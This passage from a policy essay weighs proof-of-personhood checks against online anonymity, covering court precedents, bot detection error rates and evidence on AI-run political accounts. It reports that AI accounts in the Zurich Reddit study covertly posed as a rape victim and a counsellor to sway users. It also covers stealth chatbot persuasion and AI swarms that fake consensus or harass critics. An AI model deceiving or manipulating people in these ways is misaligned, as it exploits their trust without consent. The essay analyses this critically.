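The remaining danger is that a future government could misuse the link between accounts and names. Reuter (2026), in *Eine Klarnamenpflicht schadet der Demokratie*, a commentary for the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, warns that a real-name rule would build a "turnkey house" for the far-right AfD, which could soon be Germany's largest party. Supporters can reply that every government inherits tax files and police databases, and that a law can require judges' orders and early deletion. Both safeguards are worth having, but a later government could repeal them and, if the link still existed, identify people from posts they wrote under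 earlier rules.

The current government is also a danger because it decides which speech is an offence. Turkey has prosecuted thousands of people, including children, for insulting President Erdoğan. German police investigated a Facebook comment that called Merz "Pinocchio", according to Democracy Without Borders. For the civil servant, the greatest risk may be an ordinary defamation claim. The minister she accuses of steering contracts to relatives could say her posts are false, as the doctor does, and ask a judge for her name. The judge would have to decide whether to unmask her before anyone had established whether her posts were true.

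## The case against checking speakers

Under every position so far, the civil servant must satisfy an issuer, an Orb operator, three friends or a ministry before she can post. Several civil-liberties groups think this requirement is the mistake, including the digital-rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Access Now, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Most of their writing concerns age checks and digital ID, but their argument also applies to proof of personhood. On this reasoning, people who must pass a check before they speak have permission to speak rather than a right to, however little the check reveals.

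Supporters of private checks think the case against checking speakers ignores the cryptography, but an issuer can still refuse people a credential, as Adler and colleagues concede. Writing about age checks that use zero-knowledge proofs, EFF argued in 2026 that an authoritarian government could press the issuer to cut somebody off from a service.

Refusing credentials can even unmask a speaker. Suppose the civil servant's ministry suspects 40 people of writing her posts, and the forum asks for a fresh proof every month. The ministry gets the issuer to suspend the credentials of half of them. If the posts continue, the writer is in the other half. Repeating this with the remaining suspects leaves one name after at most six rounds, without breaking any cryptography. The method fails if the forum checks people only at sign-up, or if she has a credential from an issuer the ministry can't influence.

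EFF also claims that the issuer could track every use of a credential, but this is wrong about blind-signed tokens and account codes, which are designed to prevent such tracking. Iain Corby, who heads a trade association for age-check companies, replied to EFF that a good design keeps the issuer from learning which site a person visits and the site from learning who the person is. He wrote, "A badly baked cake does not mean its ingredients are defective." He is right about the underlying techniques, but users get whatever system their government builds. The EU's age-check app was released with its zero-knowledge features working only in a demonstration build, according to EFF, and a researcher with a quickly written browser extension got the app to accept the same "over 18" token repeatedly. EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* adds that the app's technical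 requirements do not guarantee unlinkability.

Other groups worry about how widespread checks would affect society. Access Now's *Digital Identity* warns that ID systems increase surveillance and further marginalize vulnerable people. CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) predicted that China's network number would hinder human rights defenders. ARTICLE 19's *Biometric technologies* calls for a moratorium on all biometric technologies until governments safeguard human rights, which would rule out the Orb. Some supporters of proof of personhood agree that the stakes are this high. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* calls it "constitutional infrastructure" that will shape who can speak.

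Britain's Online Safety Act requires the most heavily regulated services, called Category 1, to let users block anyone who has not verified their identity. Verification is optional on paper, but Wikipedia's users all edit the same pages, so a verified user could lock unverified editors out of anything he had written. The Wikimedia Foundation would in effect have to verify its volunteers, as EFF and ARTICLE 19 argued in support of its legal challenge. The Record's *Wikipedia's operator loses challenge to UK Online Safety Act rules* reported that the foundation sued pre-emptively because it expected Wikipedia to be placed in Category 1. Mr Justice Johnson (2025), in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, dismissed the claim but said this did not give anyone permission to impede Wikipedia's work significantly.

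### Names and permits in the American courts

American law on anonymous speech grew out of demands for names. In the 1950s Alabama, while trying to drive out the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, demanded a list of its members in the state. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NAACP did not have to hand it over. Members whose names had come out earlier had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so disclosure would frighten people out of joining. It made no difference that the threats came from private citizens, because the state's demand would have exposed members to them.

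*Talley v. California* (1960) concerned handbills urging a boycott of certain Los Angeles merchants. The city banned any handbill that did not carry the names and addresses of the people behind it. The Court struck down the ban because fear of reprisal might deter peaceful discussion.

Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them unsigned. According to the FEC, the US election regulator, she continued after learning that state law required her name on them. Ohio fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a Supreme Court majority threw out the fine and called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". The Ohio law applied to truthful leaflets as well as false ones, to individuals acting alone, and to leaflets handed out months before a vote. In dissent, Scalia (1995) objected that every state except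 California had a similar law.

*Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002) comes closest to a personhood check. An Ohio village required anyone going door to door for a cause to get a permit from the mayor's office, which issued them free and more or less automatically. Jehovah's Witnesses sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them eight to one. The majority said the rule made applicants give up their anonymity, silenced people who would rather not ask the government for a licence, and kept anyone from speaking to a neighbour on the spur of the moment. Residents who wanted to be left alone could put up a "No Solicitation" sign.

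The society that won this case later tried to unmask a critic, a Jehovah's Witness who posted on Reddit as Darkspilver. It pursued a copyright claim over an advertisement that Darkspilver had copied from its magazine. A magistrate judge ordered disclosure of Darkspilver's identity, but EFF got the order overturned on appeal. This protected Darkspilver, who feared that their community would cut them off. Opponents of checks think people should be able to speak first, and anyone with a grievance should have to persuade a court afterwards.

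In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Supreme Court justices upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. They reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that this power includes requiring proof of age. They concluded that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification" and that the burden on adults was therefore incidental.

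That word decides which test a law must pass. Under strict scrutiny, a government must show that it chose the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which the Court applied in the Texas case, a law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, wanted strict scrutiny because she thought adults would avoid a site that required information somebody might hack or subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the majority opinion. Thirty years earlier, in the Ohio leaflet case, Thomas (1995) had written that the First Amendment, as originally understood, protected anonymous political leafletting.

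Civil-liberties groups say the Texas ruling applies only to material that states may lawfully keep from children. In a June 2026 brief against a Louisiana law that makes social networks verify every user's age, the ACLU (2026), EFF, the Wikimedia Foundation and others argued that ordinary political posts are lawful for everyone, so the law burdens adults directly. They also argued that all users would lose the ability to speak anonymously.

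Appeals courts have been less receptive this year. In March the Ninth Circuit declined to find that California's age-estimation rule violates the First Amendment in all its applications (Bloomberg Law, *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026). In June the Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law on parental consent (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors*, 2026). In October the Eleventh Circuit let Florida keep young children off some social networks because the law does not regulate content (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026).

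The Eleventh Circuit also ruled for Georgia, whose law requires platforms to verify the age of every user. The trial judge had found that the law chills anonymous speech, according to Fortune (2025). The appeals judges reversed her because NetChoice, the trade group that sued, had not shown how the law would work across all the sites it covers. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports that NetChoice hadn't listed all of its affected members. A better-documented challenge could therefore still succeed on anonymity grounds.

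### Europe and the United Nations

David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, went further than any American court. In his 2015 report on encryption and anonymity, he urged states not to require identification for online services or registration of SIM cards. His recommendations are not binding, and many countries still require SIM card registration.

Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the states they concern. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), Austrian politicians wanted to know who had insulted them in a newspaper's online comments, and Austrian courts ordered the publisher to hand over the users' data. The European Court found that this violated the publisher's freedom of expression, because the Austrian courts had not weighed the commenters' anonymity in a political debate against the politicians' interests. It also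 said that online anonymity is not an absolute right. If the civil servant's minister asks a European judge for her name, she can cite this ruling, but it does not guarantee that the judge will refuse.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Facebook's real-name policy in January 2022. The ruling concerned two users who had accepted the company's terms before the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018. Under the German statute that applied to them, Facebook had to let them appear under a pseudonym but could still demand their real names when they registered, so the pseudonyms remained traceable. Manuel Atug, an IT security consultant who opposes Merz's plan, goes further and says the German constitution protects the right to make anonymous statements, according to heise online.

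### Does a right to anonymity cover a check without names?

A government defending a personhood mandate would argue that it avoids the harm in the older cases. The NAACP's members, the Los Angeles boycotters and McIntyre risked retaliation because the law demanded their names, which a well-built credential would not reveal. Even Kaye's recommendation is about identification, and an account code identifies nobody. The mandate would also apply regardless of what people wrote. Georgia's lawyers made a similar argument for the state's age checks, quoting the Fifth Circuit's remark that a Texas law "may not regulate speech at all", according to MLex's *Georgia says state social media parental consent law bolstered by Texas win* (2026).

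The Texas pornography ruling could help such a government too. According to the Congressional Research Service, a broad reading of the ruling may mean that a law aimed at unprotected speech, such as fraud, faces only intermediate scrutiny for the burden it places on other speakers. A legislature could say that it was targeting fraudulent accounts and that honest users merely had to show a token to gain access.

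The village permit case is the opponents' best precedent. A credential would avoid the loss of anonymity, but two of the harms the justices named would remain. Some people would still refuse on principle to ask for one. A clerk who discovered a fraud on a Friday night but had never enrolled would still have to wait to speak about it, although someone already enrolled could prove personhood in a second. Opponents could add that many automated posts are lawful, since a person who uses software to publish an opinion is still expressing it. A mandate would then burden everyone's speech to stop fraud by some, much as Ohio's ban on anonymous leaflets burdened truthful ones.

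An American court that followed the permit case would probably strike down a law requiring a personhood check for every political post. A narrower law, covering paid advertisements or online petitions, would be more likely to survive, and the justices suggested that the village might have been able to defend a permit requirement limited to commercial selling. The First Amendment restrains governments, however, and a private site may choose whom it publishes, so these arguments don't help the civil servant if the forum adopts the check on its own initiative. European legislators can restrict private platforms, as the German statute did, but opponents who want to persuade a forum's owners need a practical alternative more than a legal precedent.

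### Putting the burden on machines

One alternative is to require people to disclose their use of machines. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. It also requires anyone who publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

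A troll farm paid to praise a minister will not obey a law that requires bots to identify themselves, though honest operators will. Enforcement can also harm human speakers. In 2018 EFF opposed a draft of California's bot law that would have made platforms act on reports of suspected bots, because people could use the reports against their opponents' human accounts. A minister's defenders who dismiss an anonymous civil servant as a bot could have reported the account under that draft.

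Signatures let a site check a machine's declaration of who runs it. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Porcelli describes, a company that runs an AI agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request it sends to a site. The site checks the signature and can then admit, label or refuse the agent. This improves on the current system, in which a site posts a file asking crawlers to stay away and relies on them to obey. But an unsigned request could come from a person or from an undeclared machine, so signatures identify only the machines whose owners choose to declare them. Signing would also identify a dissident who ran her own bot.

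Forums can also limit what any account can do. If new accounts may post only twice a day, an attacker who opens 1,000 of them with about $100 of rented phone numbers could still post 2,000 times a day. The limit works better if the forum also shows a new account's posts to few readers until established members respond to them. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, told heise online that Europe should force platforms to reform the "toxic algorithms" that rank posts and reward outrage, whoever writes it. Any of these rules would help the civil servant, who has two years of standing, but they would hurt the next whistleblower, who would be starting without any.

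A forum can look for accounts that work together by comparing their behaviour. If it has 10,000 posts a month and an ordinary member votes for 100 of them, two members who choose independently would agree on about one post, because 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1. Two accounts that agree on 60 probably have the same operator or the same interests. A residents' group that shares links in a private chat and then votes for them looks much like a small troll farm, so this method risks flagging genuine campaigners. An attacker can also disguise coordination by having each account add random votes.

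The last approach is to let communities and readers decide whom to trust. Small communities choose moderators who know the regulars, and readers pick their own filters. Wikipedia's volunteers can judge an edit by its sources without knowing who made it. This approach suits the civil servant, whose readers trust her because of her record. It is much harder to use on a site that ranks posts by strangers' votes, as Digg did before bots helped to close it.

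### Counting the detector's mistakes

Unless machines declare themselves, most of these measures require the forum to guess which accounts are machines. On a site with 1,000,000 accounts, 5% of them machines, a detector that catches 95% of machines and wrongly flags 2% of people would flag 47,500 machines and 19,000 people. More than a quarter of the flagged accounts would belong to people. That share depends heavily on how common machines are. Meta estimates that about 4% of its monthly users are false accounts, according to Porcelli.

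| Share of accounts that are machines | Machines caught | People wrongly flagged | Machines flagged | People flagged | People among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 5% | 95% | 2% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 29% |
| 30% | 95% | 2% | 285,000 | 14,000 | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 61% |

The second row is still a good result for opponents of universal checks. A site-wide check would make 950,000 people prove they are human, while the detector would wrongly flag 19,000, one-fiftieth as many. But the site has to keep running the detector. If it did so every month and the mistakes were independent, about 21% of people would be wrongly flagged within a year. In practice the mistakes would fall repeatedly on the same people, which would spare most users but be worse for the rest.

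Real detectors seem to fall well short of the one in the example. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) tested 35 of them, including on a million Twitter accounts of which about 14% were bots. The usual score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most bots and flags few people. None scored above about 0.6 on those accounts, where the detector in the example would score 0.92. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) explained why some earlier results had looked better in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*. Very simple rules did nearly as well as the best detectors on most collections of sample accounts, and detectors trained on some collections did poorly on others because they had learned the quirks of a sample rather than what bots have in common.

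Both studies used data that outsiders could see, and they predate today's AI agents. A platform also has network addresses, device information and the timing of clicks, so its own detectors probably do better. But agents now write and behave more like people than the bots of 2022 did.

Software that detects AI writing from the text alone has improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial tool almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on their samples. But a forum's operators want to know whether a person is behind the account, and people use AI to translate or polish what they write. The civil servant might have a model rewrite her posts so that colleagues can't recognise her style, and a perfect text detector would then flag every post.

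People cannot be relied on to tell when they are dealing with a machine. Porcelli cites a study in which 4,600 participants could not pick out self-descriptions written by a language model. In another, judges talked to a person and a machine and had to identify the human. They chose the model 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a humanlike persona.

Wrongful flags would matter less if appeals were easy, but at ten minutes each, 19,000 appeals would take a single moderator about a year and a half of full-time work. Agents can write appeals too, and if all 66,500 flagged accounts appealed, the work would take more than five years. Moderators would soon want a quicker way to tell which flagged accounts belong to people, and Reddit already runs checks of this kind on suspicious accounts. The civil servant would be more likely than most users to face such a check, because she hides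 her address with Tor, avoids personal details and perhaps disguises her style, all of which bots do too. An anonymous credential would let her clear the flag without giving her name, but she wouldn't need one if a moderator could look at her two years of posts.

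## How far AI-run accounts distort political debate

Checking that every speaker is a person has drawbacks even when the check works, so the case for it depends on how much harm fake speakers do. People who call the threat large tend to treat three claims as one: that AI-run accounts are numerous, that readers cannot tell them from people, and that they change minds or decisions. The evidence is good for some of this and weak for the rest.

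### Counting machines

Programs generate more than half of web traffic, but most of them only read pages. Porcelli reports that some AI crawlers fetch hundreds of thousands of pages for every visitor they send back to a site.

Bots' share of traffic can therefore overstate or understate their share of the debate. Suppose a forum's 1,000 members each load 50 pages a day, and one crawler loads 60,000. The crawler generates 55% of the traffic but writes no comments. Now replace it with 100 fake accounts that each post 20 comments a day, loading one page per comment. They generate less than 4% of the traffic, but if the members write 2,000 comments a day in total, the fake accounts write half of the forum's comments.

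Platforms' own estimates of fake accounts are more relevant. Meta estimates that 4% of its monthly users are false accounts and about 10% are duplicates, the extra accounts of people who already have one. A strict one-account rule would therefore remove more than twice as many duplicates as false accounts, and some of those duplicates presumably belong to people like the civil servant. Meta may also be undercounting false accounts, since a good imitation of a person is hard to recognise in any sample.

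Other figures estimate how much online text AI produces. Porcelli cites an estimate that AI wrote or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Face ID on Reddit?*, studies suggest that AI had probably generated up to 15% of Reddit posts by 2025. These figures include chatbot text that people post themselves, so they do not show how many political comments come from accounts with no person behind them.

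### Whether readers can tell

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that judges took a model for the human 73% of the time. They recruited 284 students and paid online participants. Each judge held two text chats at once for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. Over 1,023 games, the results depended heavily on the machine's instructions.

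| Machine | Instructions | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, from OpenAI | Act like an introverted young person who uses internet slang | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, from Meta | The same | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Convince the judge that you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | The same | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Fixed rules | 23% |

An operator can write the more effective instructions in a few minutes. Because the judge had to pick one of the two as the human, a score of 73% means judges mistook the real person for the machine in nearly three out of four games. When the minister's defenders call the civil servant a bot, a short conversation with her would not settle whether they are right.

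The test lasted only five minutes, whereas her regular readers have two years of posts to judge by. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did, and in 61% of games they made small talk. Forum readers are at a disadvantage to the judges in one respect, because nobody tells them that a machine is present and they rarely question a comment's author. The models tested are also at least a year and a half old, and stronger ones have followed.

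### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested both deception and persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling the users. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

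Software removed posts that required knowledge of recent events, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Models wrote 16 drafts for each post, and another model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the accounts posted them after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| Kind of reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
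|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% |
| Community style | Training on comments that had earned deltas before | 9.0% |
| Human comments on the forum | | 2.7% |

The personalised replies also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, members who had earned at least 30 deltas. According to the summary, no user suggested during the experiment that AI had written the comments.

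The size of the advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. The team left out posts that users later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the average success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. The team also did not randomise the human comparison. People choose which posts to answer, and few write 16 drafts of a reply, as the AI did. A delta shows only that a poster granted a point, on a forum for people who have asked to be challenged, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted.

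Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Part of their success may therefore come from invented personal experience, which a human could also have used.

The forum's moderators objected that the team had broken a rule against AI comments and manipulated people without their consent. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify the study. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, which the forum needs to work.

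The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. The university later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

Controlled studies also find that models are persuasive once someone is talking to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 17 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Models persuaded more when they gave more information, and tailoring the argument to the person helped less than training a model to persuade or telling it to argue with information. Personal details also added little in the Zurich results, only about one percentage point.

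AI models can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had British adults chat with a model for about seven minutes. Participants could then sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. A persuasive chat raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The gains came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

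All these participants were paid to pay attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using AI as they pleased. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another got a version that quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat.

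Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open chat moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

The quiet version raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. This limited exposure explains only a small part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was just 0.068. They typically read about 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users of the persuasive version were also more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

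This experiment tests a company that steers its own customers, so its results apply only partly to fake accounts. People open a political forum to read about politics, so an AI-run account there would not have to wait for a chance to bring it up. But most comments are as short as the chatbot's asides, and few readers stay for a seven-minute argument with a stranger. The forum in the Zurich experiment is an exception because its members ask for such arguments.

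### Swarms and false majorities

Fake accounts can also influence people by their number, even if none of them argues well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this danger. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied words, adapt to replies, and need little human supervision. Older bots were fairly easy to spot because they repeated one another.

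The main harm expected from AI-run accounts is a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable only if the others made up their minds independently. Suppose a civil servant publishes some figures, and a reader has no idea whether they are right but assumes that any commenter is correct 60% of the time. Each independent commenter who calls the figures wrong multiplies the odds that they are wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After ten such comments the odds are about 58 to 1, so the reader should be 98% sure that the figures are wrong. If one person runs all ten accounts, they count as one opinion, and the reader should be only 60% sure. If a minister pays that person to call the figures wrong whatever the truth, the comments are not evidence at all, and the reader should stay at 50%.

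Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional, and they concede that the best-known earlier operation achieved little. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, ran fake accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Sceptics see this result as typical of such campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues think it shows the limits of human staff, who cost money, work slowly and can test only a few messages, and they expect AI to remove those limits.

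Who is right depends on whether the Russian operation lacked cheap, convincing text or readers. AI now supplies the text, but if the operation lacked readers, AI will mostly add posts that nobody sees. The study by Velez and colleagues suggests that an audience is hard to get. On sites that rank posts by votes, however, an operator with enough accounts can get a post seen by voting it up, and Digg's staff said that bots had undermined its voting in this way. Velez and colleagues also point out that even an effect as small as the one they measured could matter in a close election.

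The argument about reach also fails when a campaign needs to reach only a few people. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass politicians, journalists and whistleblowers with abuse that looks spontaneous, and that the targets may withdraw from public life before a platform works out what is happening. A thousand accounts could drive the civil servant off the forum even if she were their only reader.

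### Fake comments to officials

Fake responses can also distort public consultations. In 2023 the British government consulted the public on youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses, and the health department classified 90,835 of them, or 76%, as fraudulent, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all the fakes opposed the restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), 81.3% of all respondents appeared to oppose restrictions, but 79.6% supported them once the fakes were removed.

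The department noticed that the fake responses didn't follow the order of the online form and often came in large numbers from a few network addresses. It excluded them and the ban became law, so the campaign changed the number of responses but not the decision. The campaign is also weak evidence about AI. The fakes contained only multiple-choice answers, which a simple script can fill in, and the "AI" label came from the *Guardian*, not from the researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore. They could not check the department's classification, because it withheld the technical data, and they could not establish who was responsible. Maani worries that later campaigns will be harder to detect.

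An email campaign may have changed a 2025 decision by southern California's air-quality agency. The agency was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters when it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan. Most of its agenda items draw only a handful of comments. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5. Public records showed that the emails had come through CiviClick, which calls itself an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote.

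It is unclear how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. The agency asked a small number of the supposed senders whether they had written, and five replied. Three of them knew nothing about the emails, which is alarming, but five replies are far too few to estimate a rate. The consultant behind the campaign said it had contacted residents and made it easy for them to object. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick did not respond to the *Los Angeles Times*' requests for comment. The board had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

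Similar complaints have followed elsewhere:

- **San Francisco Bay Area.** At least ten emails about air-pollution rules went to officials in the names of people who had not agreed to send them, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the southern California plan. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that the Bay Area group accused of using AI against the rules had received $150,000 from the oil company Chevron, and that it claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay.
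- **Ohio.** Officials have received a wave of apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

In neither place has anyone shown how much the messages influenced officials.

### What one account per person would change

A personhood credential limits how many accounts one party can run. This helps against harms that depend on the number of accounts, as long as people don't lend their credentials to AI agents.

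| Harm | Effect of one account per person | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One operator casts thousands of votes | Large | The operator gets one vote |
| Scripts flood a multiple-choice consultation | Large | Each person can answer once |
| Someone sends comments in other people's names | Large, if officials require the credential | A name and an email address would no longer be enough |
| A swarm fakes a majority or harasses a critic | Moderate | The operator has one account but can post from it all day |
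| One machine-run account argues persuasively | None | One account is enough |
| A real person posts machine-written text | None | The credential does not cover who wrote the words |
| A chatbot persuades its own users | None | It needs no account on the forum |

The Zurich experiment belongs in the fifth row. Its accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is roughly 15 a day, few enough that one verified person could have posted them all from a single account, although a member who claimed to be both a rape victim and a trauma counsellor might have raised suspicion.

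The credential can do even less about real people who use AI to write. Suppose a resident has a chatbot draft an objection to a building project and sends it under his own name. He is a real neighbour, though he might never have bothered to write without help. In the petition experiment, too, the signatures came from real people, whom a model had persuaded to sign.

Real users' opinions may also shift in the same direction because they use the same AI tool. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compared people's texts with versions edited by language models, and used the differences to simulate a social network in which some members always post the edited version. In such a network, a consistent slant in the editing can shift the average opinion even though every account belongs to a person.

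Schroeder and colleagues call proof-of-human checks "no panacea". They cite the familiar problems with identity papers, biometrics and real-name rules, and add that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Still, they consider stronger proof of where posts come from one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, with periodic re-checks and small subscription fees to deter bots.

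The evidence is strongest where a site or an office counts people, as with votes and multiple-choice consultations. That favours requiring proof of personhood only for what is counted and leaving speech open. A forum could require a credential to vote but let anyone post, much as Ford would count only the likes that come with a token. A health department could require one for multiple-choice questions and judge written answers by their content. The civil servant could then go on writing without enrolling. A hundred fake readers could still agree in her comment threads that she is lying, and no study described here has measured how many real readers would believe them.

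## Whether a verified speaker can stay unidentified

If the forum required a credential only for voting, the civil servant could go on posting without one. If it required one for posting, and hers were a well-built anonymous credential, the forum would hold an account code that neither it nor the issuer could trace to her enrolment. She could still be identified from the records left by enrolling and connecting, from facts in her posts, or from similarities to her other writing, and somebody could force her to unlock her phone. A credential makes some of these dangers worse, but others would be just as serious without one.

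### Records that the check leaves

A blind signature does not hide when a speaker collects a token, so Porcelli has browsers collect tokens in advance. Suppose 100,000 people collect tokens from one issuer each month, spread evenly, so that two or three do so in any minute. If the speaker collected her token while visiting the forum, the forum and the issuer could together narrow her identity to those two or three people, and probably to one after a second such visit on another day. If she had collected it weeks earlier, she could be any of tens of thousands.

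A wallet that shows each site a signed credential, with no blind signature, protects her less. The state can give her several copies to use once each, which stops sites from recognising her between visits. But the state knows which copies it gave her, so it can still identify her if a site shares its records. Unless she uses Tor, her internet provider can also see that she contacts an issuer and a forum, though not what she exchanges with them.

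The documents people show at enrolment attract thieves. In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users who had complied with the chat service's age checks, according to Fortune (2026). Discord blamed a contractor, 5CA, and said the breach affected only people who had dealt with its support or safety staff. The hackers claimed to have 2.1 million ID photos, a figure Discord disputes. Users had sent in their documents to settle questions about their accounts, so anyone with the full records could probably match legal names to pseudonyms.

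A far larger collection appeared in September 2026. Torpey's *Identity Verification Is Broken* (2026) reported that a criminal service called Nexus was offering more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences, along with more than 10 million other identity cards and more than 3 million travel documents. IDScan, an identity-checking company, then said that an intruder may have copied customer records, including names and licence numbers. Smalley's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (2026) reported that the company did not say how many people were affected and told search engines not to list its notice. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) reported that the intruders had access for more than a year.

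Kolas (2026) argues in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove this danger, because somebody still has to check an identity document at the start. He is right, and South Korea's identity checks had already led to a large theft of personal data. But the harm depends on what the issuer keeps. If it stores only used passport numbers and a separate list of hashes, thieves learn who enrolled but not what anyone wrote. That could still endanger a dissident in a country where few people enrol. The Discord case was worse for pseudonymous users because one contractor handled both identity documents and accounts.

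### How few facts single someone out

The civil servant's own posts are probably a greater danger to her anonymity than the records of the check. The size of her anonymity set can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining people in half. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and halving that number 33 times leaves about one, so 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on earth. A fact that is true of one person in n gives log₂ n bits. A person's sex gives one bit, and a birthday without the year gives log₂ 365, or about 8.5.

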